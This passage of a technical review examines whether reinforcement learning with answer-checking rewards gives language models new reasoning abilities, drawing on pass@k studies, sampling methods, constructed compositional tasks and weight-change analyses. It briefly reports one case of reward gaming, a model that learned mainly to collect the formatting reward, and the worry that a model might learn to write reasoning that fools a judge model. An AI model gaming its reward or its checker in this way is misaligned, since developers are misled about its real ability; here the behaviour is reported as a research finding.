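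Distillation did better than RL at high $k$. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model stayed above its base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, along the whole pass@k curve, while Oat-Zero, trained by RL from the same base, did not. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation brings in new reasoning patterns from the teacher. This agrees with the theory, in which the limit on outcome rewards does not apply to training on outside examples. But the distilled model was trained on 800,000 examples from a much larger model, while Oat-Zero had a small RL run, so the two differ in the amount of training as well as the method.

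### Lucky guesses at large k

With enough attempts, a model can get the final answer to a mathematics problem right by accident. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed uniformly at random would find the answer to about 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. The base model's high scores at large $k$ might therefore include many correct answers that it reached without valid reasoning.

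Yue and colleagues expected this objection and read some of the answers to the hardest problems each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 such problems and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed the 12 problems that the base model could occasionally answer without reasoning. The curves for the remaining 18 were similar to the earlier ones. The base model had solved seven hard problems, with sound reasoning for five and one unclear case, and the RL-trained model had solved six, with sound reasoning for four.

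Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked reasoning on a far larger scale. Their metric, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning before the answer) are correct. They used an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to judge each chain three times. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which another team had trained from it by RL on 17,000 mathematics problems.

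They found the same crossing as Yue and colleagues on ordinary pass@k, but on the stricter metric the RL-trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every $k$ up to 1,024. The gap was larger on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training. On a 2024 problem about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the base model wrongly treated the rhombus as a square but still got the right answer, 480.

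The advantage did not extend to every benchmark. On MATH-500 and a smaller competition set, the base model could reason its way to most answers within a few attempts, so RL had little room to improve on it. On Minerva, where Yue and colleagues had found the 9-point deficit, Wen and colleagues found no improvement from RL even with the stricter metric. They attribute this to the training data, which contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers, while Minerva has many physics problems and free-form answers.

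A judge that is itself a reasoning model might prefer reasoning that looks like its own. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that RL may instead have taught the model to write chains of thought in which this particular judge finds no errors. They inspected some cases by hand and agreed with the judge. Some disagreement remains between the two checks. Yue and colleagues read the answers themselves but covered only a handful of AIME problems and a weaker RL model, while Wen and colleagues used a fallible judge to check many more answers. For mathematics, guessing clearly inflates the base model's score at large $k$, but nobody has established by how much.

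Programming gives cleaner evidence because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck. Wen and colleagues compared DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which NVIDIA trained from it with RL. On most of six versions of LiveCodeBench, the RL-trained model kept its lead up to 1,024 attempts. A second RL model from the same starting point, Skywork-OR1, also kept its lead on the newest version, and at large $k$ the models differed only on medium and hard problems. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite for DeepCoder-14B, which was trained from a larger distilled model. The type of task therefore can't explain the difference, and the training recipe probably matters.

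### Why rewarding answers can improve reasoning

The reward in these runs depends only on the answer, so it may seem surprising that the reasoning got better. Wen and colleagues explain it with a short calculation. Suppose that sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability $\alpha$ and flawed reasoning with a lower probability $\beta$, and that a share $p_c$ of the rollouts are sound. In a large GRPO group, the average advantages are

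$$A_{\text{sound}} = \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{flawed}} = -\frac{p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $\alpha = 0.9$, $\beta = 0.2$ and $p_c = 0.3$, sound rollouts get about $+1.0$ on average and flawed ones about $-0.43$. Training favours sound reasoning without ever checking it. The argument fails on problems where a mistaken habit produces the right answer more often than proper reasoning does.

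GRPO also stops correcting flawed reasoning on a problem once the model always answers it correctly, because the outcome reward then provides no signal. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model answered most of the training problems correctly nearly every time after 400 steps, but for the median problem only about 70% of the correct answers had sound reasoning.

The DAPO rerun also bears on repeatability. In the 2025 preprint of the paper, Wen and colleagues report that it ran for more than two weeks on 32 GPUs and reached about 44% on AIME 2024, compared with the 50% that DAPO's developers had published. They add that another group's reproduction reached a similar score. DeepSeek's own RL run on the same base model reached 47.0%. Other groups therefore obtained most of the gain, but their scores were below the published figure.

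Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B on solutions from the RL-trained DAPO-Qwen-32B. The copy nearly matched that model, both with one attempt and with many. Fine-tuning on the base model's own correct answers to the same questions helped less. This suggests that RL had produced better solutions than the base model's correct answers, and had not only made the same solutions more frequent.

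### Narrow training and short runs

Most of the RL models in these comparisons came from small projects. Those in the main mathematics comparison of Yue and colleagues had trained only on GSM8K and MATH problems. Perhaps RL looks limited because these models had received little of it. This explanation fits Lambert's view that elicitation describes light post-training better than it describes the large RL runs at the frontier.

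NVIDIA's ProRL project trained for longer and on more varied tasks. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one field, such as mathematics, and had ended before the model could explore properly. The team reported new reasoning patterns after its longer training but acknowledged a loss of capacity as measured by pass@k. ProRL therefore only partly supports the objection.

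The extended GRPO run suggests that the variety of training problems matters more than the length of training. Tripling the number of steps on the same 2,000 problems made the high-$k$ results worse. Yue and colleagues accept much of this, and their slides restrict their conclusion to RL as open projects currently practise it. Their suggestions for getting past the base model's limits include more varied data, better exploration, rewards for intermediate steps, and agents that learn from tools and outside information.

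### Reinforcement learning on unfinished base models

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested whether the loss at high $k$ comes from RL itself or from the SFT that usually precedes it. They pre-trained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and saved checkpoints during training. From each checkpoint, they trained separate models with RL alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by RL, using problems with published solutions.

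After only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, RL raised single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, RL alone did about as well as SFT followed by RL, even though the RL-only model had seen no worked solutions during post-training.

SFT raised pass@32 considerably, and RL after SFT lowered it slightly while raising pass@1. RL applied directly to the checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. Bansal and colleagues suggest that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so RL could only refine them, whereas without SFT the model had to find its own solutions.

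This weakens the claim that RL always trades coverage for reliability, but it is poor evidence that RL created new abilities. A problem that the checkpoint solves once in 500 attempts has a pass@32 of only 6%. If RL raises the success rate to 10%, pass@32 rises to 97%, even though the checkpoint could already solve the problem occasionally. Comparisons at much larger $k$ would be needed to distinguish new abilities from more reliable use of existing ones.

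The explanation also doesn't fit well with the results of Yue and colleagues, whose mathematics models lost coverage even though they went straight from base model to RL, without SFT. One possible reason is that Qwen2.5's pre-training included so many worked solutions that it had much the same effect as SFT. Another is that the loss only appears beyond 32 attempts. Neither paper resolves the discrepancy.

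The ranking changed when SFT used more varied solutions. The standard SFT runs used one solution per problem, but when Bansal and colleagues used all the available ones, about 23 per problem, SFT alone beat both RL routes at $k = 8$ and $k = 32$. On the harder MATH problems, direct RL also did worse than SFT followed by RL. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the pre-training narrowed that gap, whereas quadrupling the model's size raised its scores without increasing the gain from RL. A developer who wants RL to work on a new kind of task may therefore do better to change the pre-training data than to build a larger model.

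On checkpoints with fewer than 10 billion tokens of pre-training, RL succeeded with some seeds and failed with others, and Bansal and colleagues report the successful runs. In the example they show, the training reward looked nearly the same for a good seed and a bad one, but the model trained with the bad seed had mostly learned to collect the small reward for correct formatting. Later checkpoints no longer had this problem, so a stronger base model made the gain from RL repeatable as well as larger.

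SFT also lowered scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, however many solutions it used, while RL left them practically unchanged. RL trains on text that the model already tends to produce, so the model may need to change less. However, the SFT runs used a learning rate 40 times as high as that of the RL runs. The two rates aren't directly comparable, but some of the decline may come from larger updates rather than from SFT itself.

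Averaging the SFT and RL updates at every step gave the highest pass@32 of any recipe with one solution per problem, and preserved scores on tasks outside mathematics. However, its pass@1 was lower than that of either method alone.

### Sampling the base model differently

If RL only makes likely solutions more likely, a better way of sampling from the base model should achieve the same thing without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this. They sample each complete response with a probability proportional to

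$$P_{\text{base}}(\text{response})^{\alpha}$$

for some $\alpha$ above 1, which favours responses that the base model already finds likely. They report single-attempt scores on a par with a leading RL method, and sometimes better.

Lowering the temperature also favours likely text, but *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains that it acts on one token at a time. Suppose a model starts an answer with "First" 60% of the time and then picks evenly among ten continuations, so that each full response has a probability of 6%. The other 40% of the time, it starts with "Let" and always continues in the same way. With $\alpha = 4$, the model starts with "First" 84% of the time at the matching low temperature, because the choice depends only on the probabilities of the first token. If whole responses are sampled with the same $\alpha$, it starts with "Let" more than 99%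 of the time, because the single "Let" response is by far the most likely.

No one can list every possible response, so the method writes part of an answer and revises it repeatedly. Each time, it picks a point, rewrites everything after it, and tends to keep the version with the higher probability under the base model. This takes many times as much computation as writing one answer. *Power-SMC* (2026) gets similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster by developing several candidates in parallel. Its pass@k also keeps rising with more attempts, while RL-trained models stop improving. Another faster version, from *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026), scored 75.8% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In the re-evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues, RL raised the same model's score from 64.3% to 79.4%. The test conditions differ, but improved sampling seems to recover a large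 part of that gain.

Two papers from October 2026 found smaller benefits. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), the original method added only 2.4 to 3.5 points on MATH-500 for three base models, and RL stayed about 8 to 12 points above it. On AIME 2025, the method raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 9.6% to 13.8%, but always choosing the most likely token gave 13.3%. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that the method beats a low temperature only when the base model already suits the task reasonably well.

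The method works when the base model's most likely responses tend to be correct. This is expected, because it uses no checker and makes those responses more frequent whether or not they are right, much like the random rewards that improved Qwen2.5-Math. The further gain from RL in the 2026 comparison shows that training with a checker does more than make likely responses more frequent. It does not show that the base model would have failed to find the extra solutions in many attempts.

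### What a rise in pass@1 is worth

Yue and colleagues themselves call RLVR "highly useful in practice". In the two-problem example, the base model needs 22 attempts to have a 90% chance of solving problem A, and someone must pick out a correct one. The trained model has the same chance with a single attempt. People have no checker for most questions they ask a language model, so the base model's occasional successes are of little use to them.

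The same gain matters more on tasks with many steps. If a task had five independent steps, each as hard as problem A, the base model would have only about a 1% chance of completing it in 1,000 attempts, while the trained model would have a 59% chance in a single attempt. Training that makes a model reliable at steps it could already sometimes do can therefore make previously impractical tasks practical.

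The loss of problem B matters most to people who have a good checker and can run many attempts, for example when searching for a proof that a computer can verify. They need only one success, and a base model or an earlier checkpoint may find it sooner. The loss can also matter to a developer who plans another round of RL, because that round can't reinforce correct solutions that the model no longer produces.

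## Experiments on constructed tasks

When a model solves a new problem after RL, outsiders usually can't tell how much of that ability came from pre-training, because they can't search the pre-training data. Some researchers avoid this difficulty by inventing tasks, so that they can teach a model certain skills, withhold others, and then measure what RL adds. Invented tasks also have exact checkers and need only small models. But they may have little in common with the problems people want models to solve.

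### Raising and lowering the starting odds

Clay and colleagues used a very simple task, writing one unpunctuated film quotation about a box of chocolates. They made two extra versions of each of four Qwen models, fine-tuning one to write the line more often and the other to avoid it. They then ran RL with a reward for producing the line, slightly reduced if the model added other text. The table gives the chance of producing the line before and after RL.

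| Model | Fine-tuned towards the line | Unmodified | Fine-tuned away from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.5% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.3% → 0.7% | 0% → 0% |

The unmodified Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps and then learned quickly. With groups of eight rollouts, about 25% of groups would contain at least one success at a success rate of 3.5%, compared with 4% of groups at a rate of 0.5%. Clay and colleagues describe the 1.7-billion-parameter model as failing entirely, but their results show it reaching 10%. The largest and newest of the four models learned nothing in its unmodified form because it never produced the line, which fits the coverage principle.

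The 3.5% starting rate is not a general threshold, since two models that started near it ended up far apart after RL. Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment with a single AIME 2025 problem, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved in 3.9% of 128 attempts. RL raised this only to 10.2%. After SFT on the correct derivation, the same model started at 26.6%, and RL raised it to 85.9%.

### How artificial the partial credit was

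Partial credit greatly improved some of these results. For the quotation, Clay and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the model's text into the target. Qwen3-1.7B then reached 48.8% instead of 10.0%, though Qwen2-1.5B reached only 7.0%. On the AIME problem, credit for intermediate steps raised the unmodified model's result from 3.9% to 92.2%.

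However, the edit-distance reward requires the exact target text, and anyone who has that could fine-tune the model on it instead. For the AIME problem, a 32-billion-parameter model checked each attempt for five milestones, worth 0.05 to 0.25 each, that the researchers had written for that problem. An answer of 118, one more than the correct 117, earned 0.6 because the researchers knew which mistake led to it. They also deducted points for repeating steps without making progress. Someone has to solve the problem before they can design such a reward. The researchers also tested the trained model on the same problem it had trained on, so the 92.2% is not evidence that it improved on any other.

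Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently detailed reward can teach behaviour that the base model practically never shows. Their results support a narrower claim, since every model that started at 0% stayed at 0%, even with partial credit. The version of the AIME model that they had trained to avoid the answer climbed to an average reward of about 0.6, the most an attempt could earn without the right answer. It had apparently relearned most of the steps, or learned to answer 118, but it never gave the correct answer.

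### From f and g to f(g(x))

A long solution usually consists of steps that the model can already do separately. RL could therefore be useful even if it only taught models to combine these steps. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 25 invented functions that transform a string of text, for instance by removing repeated letters. The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so a model couldn't guess what they did.

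First, the team taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the functions one at a time. The model saw each definition only while generating worked examples. The team then fine-tuned it on its correct answers with the definitions removed from the prompts, so it had to remember what each function did. In the second stage, they ran GRPO with a reward for the correct final string. The test problems combined functions that had not appeared in the RL problems.

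RL on single functions brought accuracy on single functions to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs and was close to zero on longer chains. RL on pairs brought accuracy on new pairs to 64%. The model also improved on chains longer than any it had trained on, from 5% to about 30% with three functions and from 1% to about 15% with four.

Accuracy fell as the chains got longer. If a model gets 64% of pairs right and its errors on each function are independent, it should get 51% of three-function chains and 41% of four-function chains right. The measured scores were well below those figures. Accuracy was at most about 6% with five functions and about 2% with six.

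SFT on the same pairs largely failed. Yuan and colleagues used rejection fine-tuning, in which a model samples answers and then trains on the correct ones. After several rounds, the model solved 15% of new pairs and never more than 2.6% of three-function chains. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* made the same comparison on another task and offers a possible reason. Rejection fine-tuning produced many shortcuts, a large share of them invalid, while RL concentrated on valid procedures that the model could reuse. Unlike rejection fine-tuning, GRPO also lowers the probability of failed attempts.

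On single functions and pairs, the pre-RL model caught up with the RL-trained one as the number of attempts grew, as in Yue and colleagues' comparisons. On longer chains, the gap widened. With five functions, the RL-trained model's lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. Random guessing is unlikely to explain this, since the answer is a whole string. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found no new abilities because they tested on problems that base models could already solve.

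This is some of the best evidence that RL can create abilities, at least for a budget of about a thousand attempts. But the starting model already solved some three-function chains, and it had just been fine-tuned on single functions only. More than half of its failures on three-function chains came from ignoring the nesting, a habit the fine-tuning may have taught. If so, part of what RL did was undo that habit. After RL on pairs, these errors disappeared, and most of the remaining failures were mistakes in applying a single function.

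Yuan and colleagues also tested the models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved 17% of three-number puzzles. After RL on combinations of string functions, it solved 35%, without any RL on Countdown. A model that received the same RL but had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

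### When combining fails

Other experiments also indicate that practicing skills separately is not enough for models to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), a set of constructed mathematics problems, RL on individual skills often raised accuracy on them above 69%, but the models nearly always failed on problems that needed two skills together. RL on combined tasks, however, does seem to improve the individual skills as well, as it did in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026).

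The evidence conflicts on whether RL can teach a model to combine skills without worked examples of combining them. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes an experiment with chains of small algebra problems, where each part depends on the result of the one before. When the SFT data included two-part chains, RL greatly improved performance on chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, RL did not improve performance, although the model could solve the individual parts. The paper notes that this finding is in tension with the string-function results.

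The difference may be due to how often each model could solve its training problems when RL began. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, the shortest possible combinations, and their model could already solve some longer ones. The RL problems in *Select and Improve* had at least three parts, so a model that had never seen a chain would probably have produced few complete solutions for RL to reinforce.

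How well a model combines skills depends on the shape of the combination as well as its length. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown and drew each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. RL-trained models could solve problems with more numbers than they had seen in training, and problems that required new tree shapes. They learned shallow, balanced trees first, such as (a + b) × (c − d). They remained unreliable on expressions with most of the calculation nested on the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)), even when these were no deeper than others they had mastered.

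### Amplification, composition and acquisition

Qu argues that these results conflict less once we know what the base model could do beforehand. Qu's two measurements, the rate of complete solutions and the model's skill at each separate step, suggest three regimes:

- **Amplification.** The model can do the steps and sometimes completes the whole task. RL can make those successes more frequent, mostly raising pass@1.
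- **Composition-limited.** The model can do the steps but almost never puts them together. RL works only if some complete solutions turn up during training. Otherwise the developer has to provide examples of combination, easier problems first, or partial credit.
- **Acquisition-limited.** The model lacks at least one of the steps. It probably needs SFT or mid-training on that step before RL can help.

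The boundaries depend on the number of rollouts, and Qu offers no principled way to set them.

Qu tested the idea with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G turns 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. Each test problem needed a sequence of two to four operations that included both F and G. Qu gave three small models different amounts of SFT and then ran the same GRPO training on all of them, with three seeds each. The table shows single-attempt accuracy on 150 new problems before and after RL.

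| SFT before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F only, then 100 mixed sequences | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F only, then 300 mixed sequences | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 mixed sequences | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
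| F and G, then 300 mixed sequences | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

In the fourth row, the most important one, all three models performed F and G almost perfectly in isolation, but none solved a single test problem in 64 attempts. The two Qwen models then learned nothing from RL, though a hundred examples of mixed sequences were enough to make RL work.

Gemma is an exception that supports the explanation. Qu found in the training data that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of the six only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000. The test before RL had 9,600 attempts, so it would more likely than not have missed successes that rare. These few successes were apparently enough for RL to build on, whereas a starting rate of 0.5% had not been enough for Qwen3-1.7B to master the film quotation. Successes on one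 of Qu's problems can help with the others because all the problems use the same two operations.

The second measurement was less successful. The models in the third row scored about zero when asked to perform G alone, but they used G correctly inside some longer sequences and improved under RL. Qu accepts that testing individual steps has not yet been shown to predict anything that the rate of complete solutions doesn't. Qu reports only averages over the three seeds, so it is unclear whether Gemma's jump to 47.6% happened in every run.

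### Training at the edge of competence

Unlike Qu and Yuan's team, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled their models' pre-training. For *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, they trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens of invented arithmetic stories. Each story is built on a network of quantities that depend on one another, and its difficulty is the number of operations needed to reach the answer. An attempt counts as correct only if every step matches the network.

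The models saw problems with 2 to 10 operations in pre-training. They occasionally solved problems with 11 to 14 operations and almost never solved those with 15 to 20. The team then ran RL on problems from different ranges. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On harder problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42%, but only when the training problems were just beyond the pre-training range. Problems the models could already solve reliably left little to learn, and very hard ones produced too few successes.

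Zhang and colleagues think this can reconcile the two sides, since Yue and colleagues tested mostly on familiar kinds of problem. It probably explains part of the disagreement. But 128 attempts is a small budget, so a large rise in pass@128 could still come from solutions the base model occasionally produced, as with the pass@32 results of Bansal and colleagues.

Another experiment changed the setting of the stories. RL on a new setting worked only if pre-training had included simple two-operation problems from it. A 0.1% share of the pre-training data was too little, but 1% was enough for RL to extend the model to problems with 20 operations. That 1% was 100 million of 10 billion tokens, and a specialised subject could easily make up a smaller share of a real pre-training set.

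The team also compared mid-training with RL at equal compute. By their formula, one RL question with six rollouts uses about as much compute as 20,000 tokens of mid-training. For problems with 11 to 14 operations, spending all or most of the budget on mid-training worked best. For the hardest problems, spending most of it on RL was better, but some mid-training still helped. The combination beat RL alone by 10.8%. So the two methods complemented each other here, and a developer who judged RL without mid-training would have underestimated it.

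Rewarding correct intermediate steps added another 4 to 5% to pass@1 on the hardest problems. This partial credit is less artificial than the milestones for a single AIME problem because a program can check any story of this kind. It still requires the network behind each story, which nobody has for an ordinary problem.

### Habits worth having before RL

Two base models of the same size can respond very differently to the same RL training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown for 250 steps of PPO. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

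Before training, Qwen more often checked its results, abandoned failing approaches, set intermediate goals and worked backwards from the target. Gandhi and colleagues suspected that these habits explained its better results, so they fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet used them. After the same RL, Llama matched or outperformed Qwen. When the fine-tuning solutions instead contained empty reasoning or placeholder text of the same length, Llama stayed at 30 to 35%, so the extra length alone did not help.

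More surprisingly, examples that displayed the habits but reached wrong answers worked just as well as correct ones. Llama needed a way of searching that RL could then refine, since it can't have benefited by memorising wrong answers. When the examples contained all four habits, RL strengthened checking and backtracking and reduced the other two. Continuing Llama's pre-training on mathematical web text selected for the same habits also enabled it to match Qwen, so the benefit did not depend on Countdown examples.

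These results come from one puzzle and two small models. Countdown suits trial and error unusually well because checking a guess takes one line of arithmetic. Backtracking may matter less on tasks where a model can't easily detect its own mistakes.

If RL builds on a model's habits, the model's score before RL may poorly predict its score afterwards. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, using real mathematics benchmarks rather than an invented task. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, which took more than a million GPU-hours. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, scores after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in final scores after RL.

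Some choices improved the score after SFT but harmed the score after RL. Repeating the SFT data eight times gave better SFT scores than repeating it twice, but clearly worse scores after RL. Training on the shortest examples improved SFT scores quickly, probably because short examples resemble what the model already writes. However, it led to weaker models after RL than training on randomly selected examples. With Qwen3 models, more SFT raised the SFT score substantially, while the score after RL stayed the same or fell. In some cases, RL on the base model without SFT would have been better.

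Kang and colleagues found two better predictors: the loss on held-out worked solutions, which rises when a model has overfitted its SFT examples, and pass@k at a large k. This result is consistent with the constructed experiments, where RL needed complete solutions to start from. It also means that a laboratory that copies an SFT recipe because of its high scores may get less from RL than the original developers did.

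### Does SFT memorise while RL generalises?

The title of Chu, Zhai and colleagues' 2025 paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, states a popular view of the two methods. They trained models on a card game involving arithmetic and on a navigation task, then changed the tasks' rules or visual appearance. RL-trained models handled the changes better than SFT-trained ones.

The experiments with string functions support the same conclusion, since RL taught a skill that carried over to new functions and rejection fine-tuning mostly did not. But the title is too general. Qu notes that even in that study, SFT helped establish output conventions and initial behaviours before RL. In Qu's own experiment, fine-tuning on 300 examples of mixed sequences took Qwen3-1.7B from 0% to 75.1% on new problems before any RL. Those problems closely resembled the examples, so the model generalised only mildly, but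 it did more than memorise answers. Training Llama on incorrect Countdown solutions also taught it a habit that it could use on other puzzles.

RL also fails to generalise when its training problems are too narrow, as it did after training on single functions. With both methods, generalisation depends heavily on what the data require the model to learn. A fair test would vary the range and quality of the SFT examples as much as the reward. A result from one card game can't show how the methods compare on broad sets of examples.

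### From toy tasks to real ones

The constructed tasks have known parts that the researchers taught the model separately. In a real proof or software project, nobody has a complete list of the skills involved, and different solutions need different skills. Yuan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work. It also makes Qu's regimes hard to apply, since a model that seems to lack a skill may just have failed a badly designed test.

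Some evidence suggests that practice on combinations helps larger models. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins pairs of existing problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. Models with 4 to 30 billion parameters trained on these pairs did better on chains of three problems than models trained with RL on the original problems. Accuracy rose from 40.3% to 69.4% for the smallest model and from 58.5% to 78.4% for the largest. But models without this practice already solved 40 to 70% of the chains, so the gains show greater reliability on tasks within reach and are not evidence that RL gave larger models an ability they lacked.

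The toy experiments also don't show how far such gains could go. Training on pairs of functions helped with chains of three and four, but the benefit faded by five or six. Zhang and colleagues recommend re-testing the model as it improves and moving on to harder problems, which would turn a single gain into a series. That might work for as long as someone can supply checkable problems just beyond the model's current reach. But their main experiments each used a fixed range of difficulty, so they don't establish how many times a model could repeat the step before it needed new skills from pre-training.

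## What fine-tuning changes inside a model

Comparing a model's weights before and after training might show whether RL adds abilities or only draws on existing ones, and it doesn't require deciding how many attempts the base model should get. In 2023, before reasoning models appeared, *LIMA* concluded from the quality of a model's answers alone that fine-tuning adds a thin layer to what pre-training has taught. Since 2025, researchers have examined the weights and the numbers a network computes as it writes.

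### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after RL. RL left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, depending on the model (86% in R1-Zero), while SFT left only 6 to 15% unchanged. The weights that RL changed were spread across nearly all the weight matrices.

The team then repeated two training runs while freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. The new models did at least as well as the originals. On MATH500, one scored 72.2%, compared with 69.8% for its original. Updating the frozen weights was therefore unnecessary, though the team had to complete a full run to find out which ones to freeze.

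Whether a weight counts as "unchanged" depends on numerical precision. Most models store weights in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.00012 apart. Training programs usually keep a more precise 32-bit copy (FP32) and round it to BF16 whenever they run the network. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) gives a typical RL learning rate of 0.000003, which is roughly how far one step moves a weight. At that rate, a weight of 0.02 would need about 20 steps in the same direction before its rounded value changed.

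*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the FP32 and BF16 copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's weights during GRPO. A single step changed about 99.5% of the FP32 weights but only 0.6% of the BF16 weights. With 8-bit rounding, only 0.07% changed. So RL adjusts almost every weight, but most of the adjustments are too small to remain after rounding.

Those figures are for single steps, and small changes accumulate over a full run. For full runs, Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. BF16 can represent finer differences than that in weights smaller than about 0.002, so this tolerance misses real changes in those weights. With a much stricter tolerance, the share of weights counted as unchanged in one of their PPO models falls from 80.8% to 52.5%.

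*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison, counting a weight as unchanged if its BF16 value was identical before and after training. It found that RL left 36 to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 18.8% for SFT.

| Trained model | Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Qwen, 1.5B | SFT | 2.8% |
| UniReason SFT | Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT | 18.8% |
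| UniReason RL | Qwen3-14B-Base | RL | 68.3% |
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-1.5B | RL | 53.8% |
| ProRL | R1-Distill-1.5B | RL, long run | 38.4% |
| UloRL | Qwen3-30B-A3B | RL | 91.7% |

A long RL run changed more than 60% of ProRL's stored weights, so RL does not always alter only a small subset. SFT still changed far more of the model than RL did in the UniReason pair, two models that started from the same base and reached similar mathematics scores.

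### Why SFT changes more

RL trains on text that the model already tends to produce, which explains much of the difference. Even with SFT, about 91% of a Qwen model's weights stayed the same when Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned it on its own correct answers. DPO on text unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged.

SFT typically uses a higher learning rate than RL, and when Zhu and colleagues raised the rate for RL, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. The number of changed weights therefore also depends partly on the learning rate.

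Zhu and colleagues argue that the structure of the pre-trained model also influences which weights RL changes. They compared five models that other groups had trained from R1-Distill-1.5B by RL, using different data and algorithms. Of the weights in one layer that at least one of two runs had changed, both runs had changed about 58%, compared with roughly 43% expected by chance. When the team scrambled a layer's weights without changing the network's function, the overlap in that layer fell to the level expected by chance.

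This doesn't fully separate the effects of structure and rounding, because small weights cross a rounding boundary most easily and scrambling can change which weights are small. But the overlap suggests that RL runs from the same base model have something in common. Mukherjee and colleagues also found overlap when they changed only the seed. About 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance.

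### Training with a rank-1 update

LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the method used for the Greek reasoning model, shows how small a change can be and still produce the gain. For each weight matrix $W$, the small matrices it trains are $B$ and $A$:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

Here $\gamma$ is a fixed scale, $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, where $r$ is the rank. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns contains 16.8 million numbers, but at rank 1, $B$ and $A$ together contain only 8,192. A rank-1 update computes a single number from the input, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the output.

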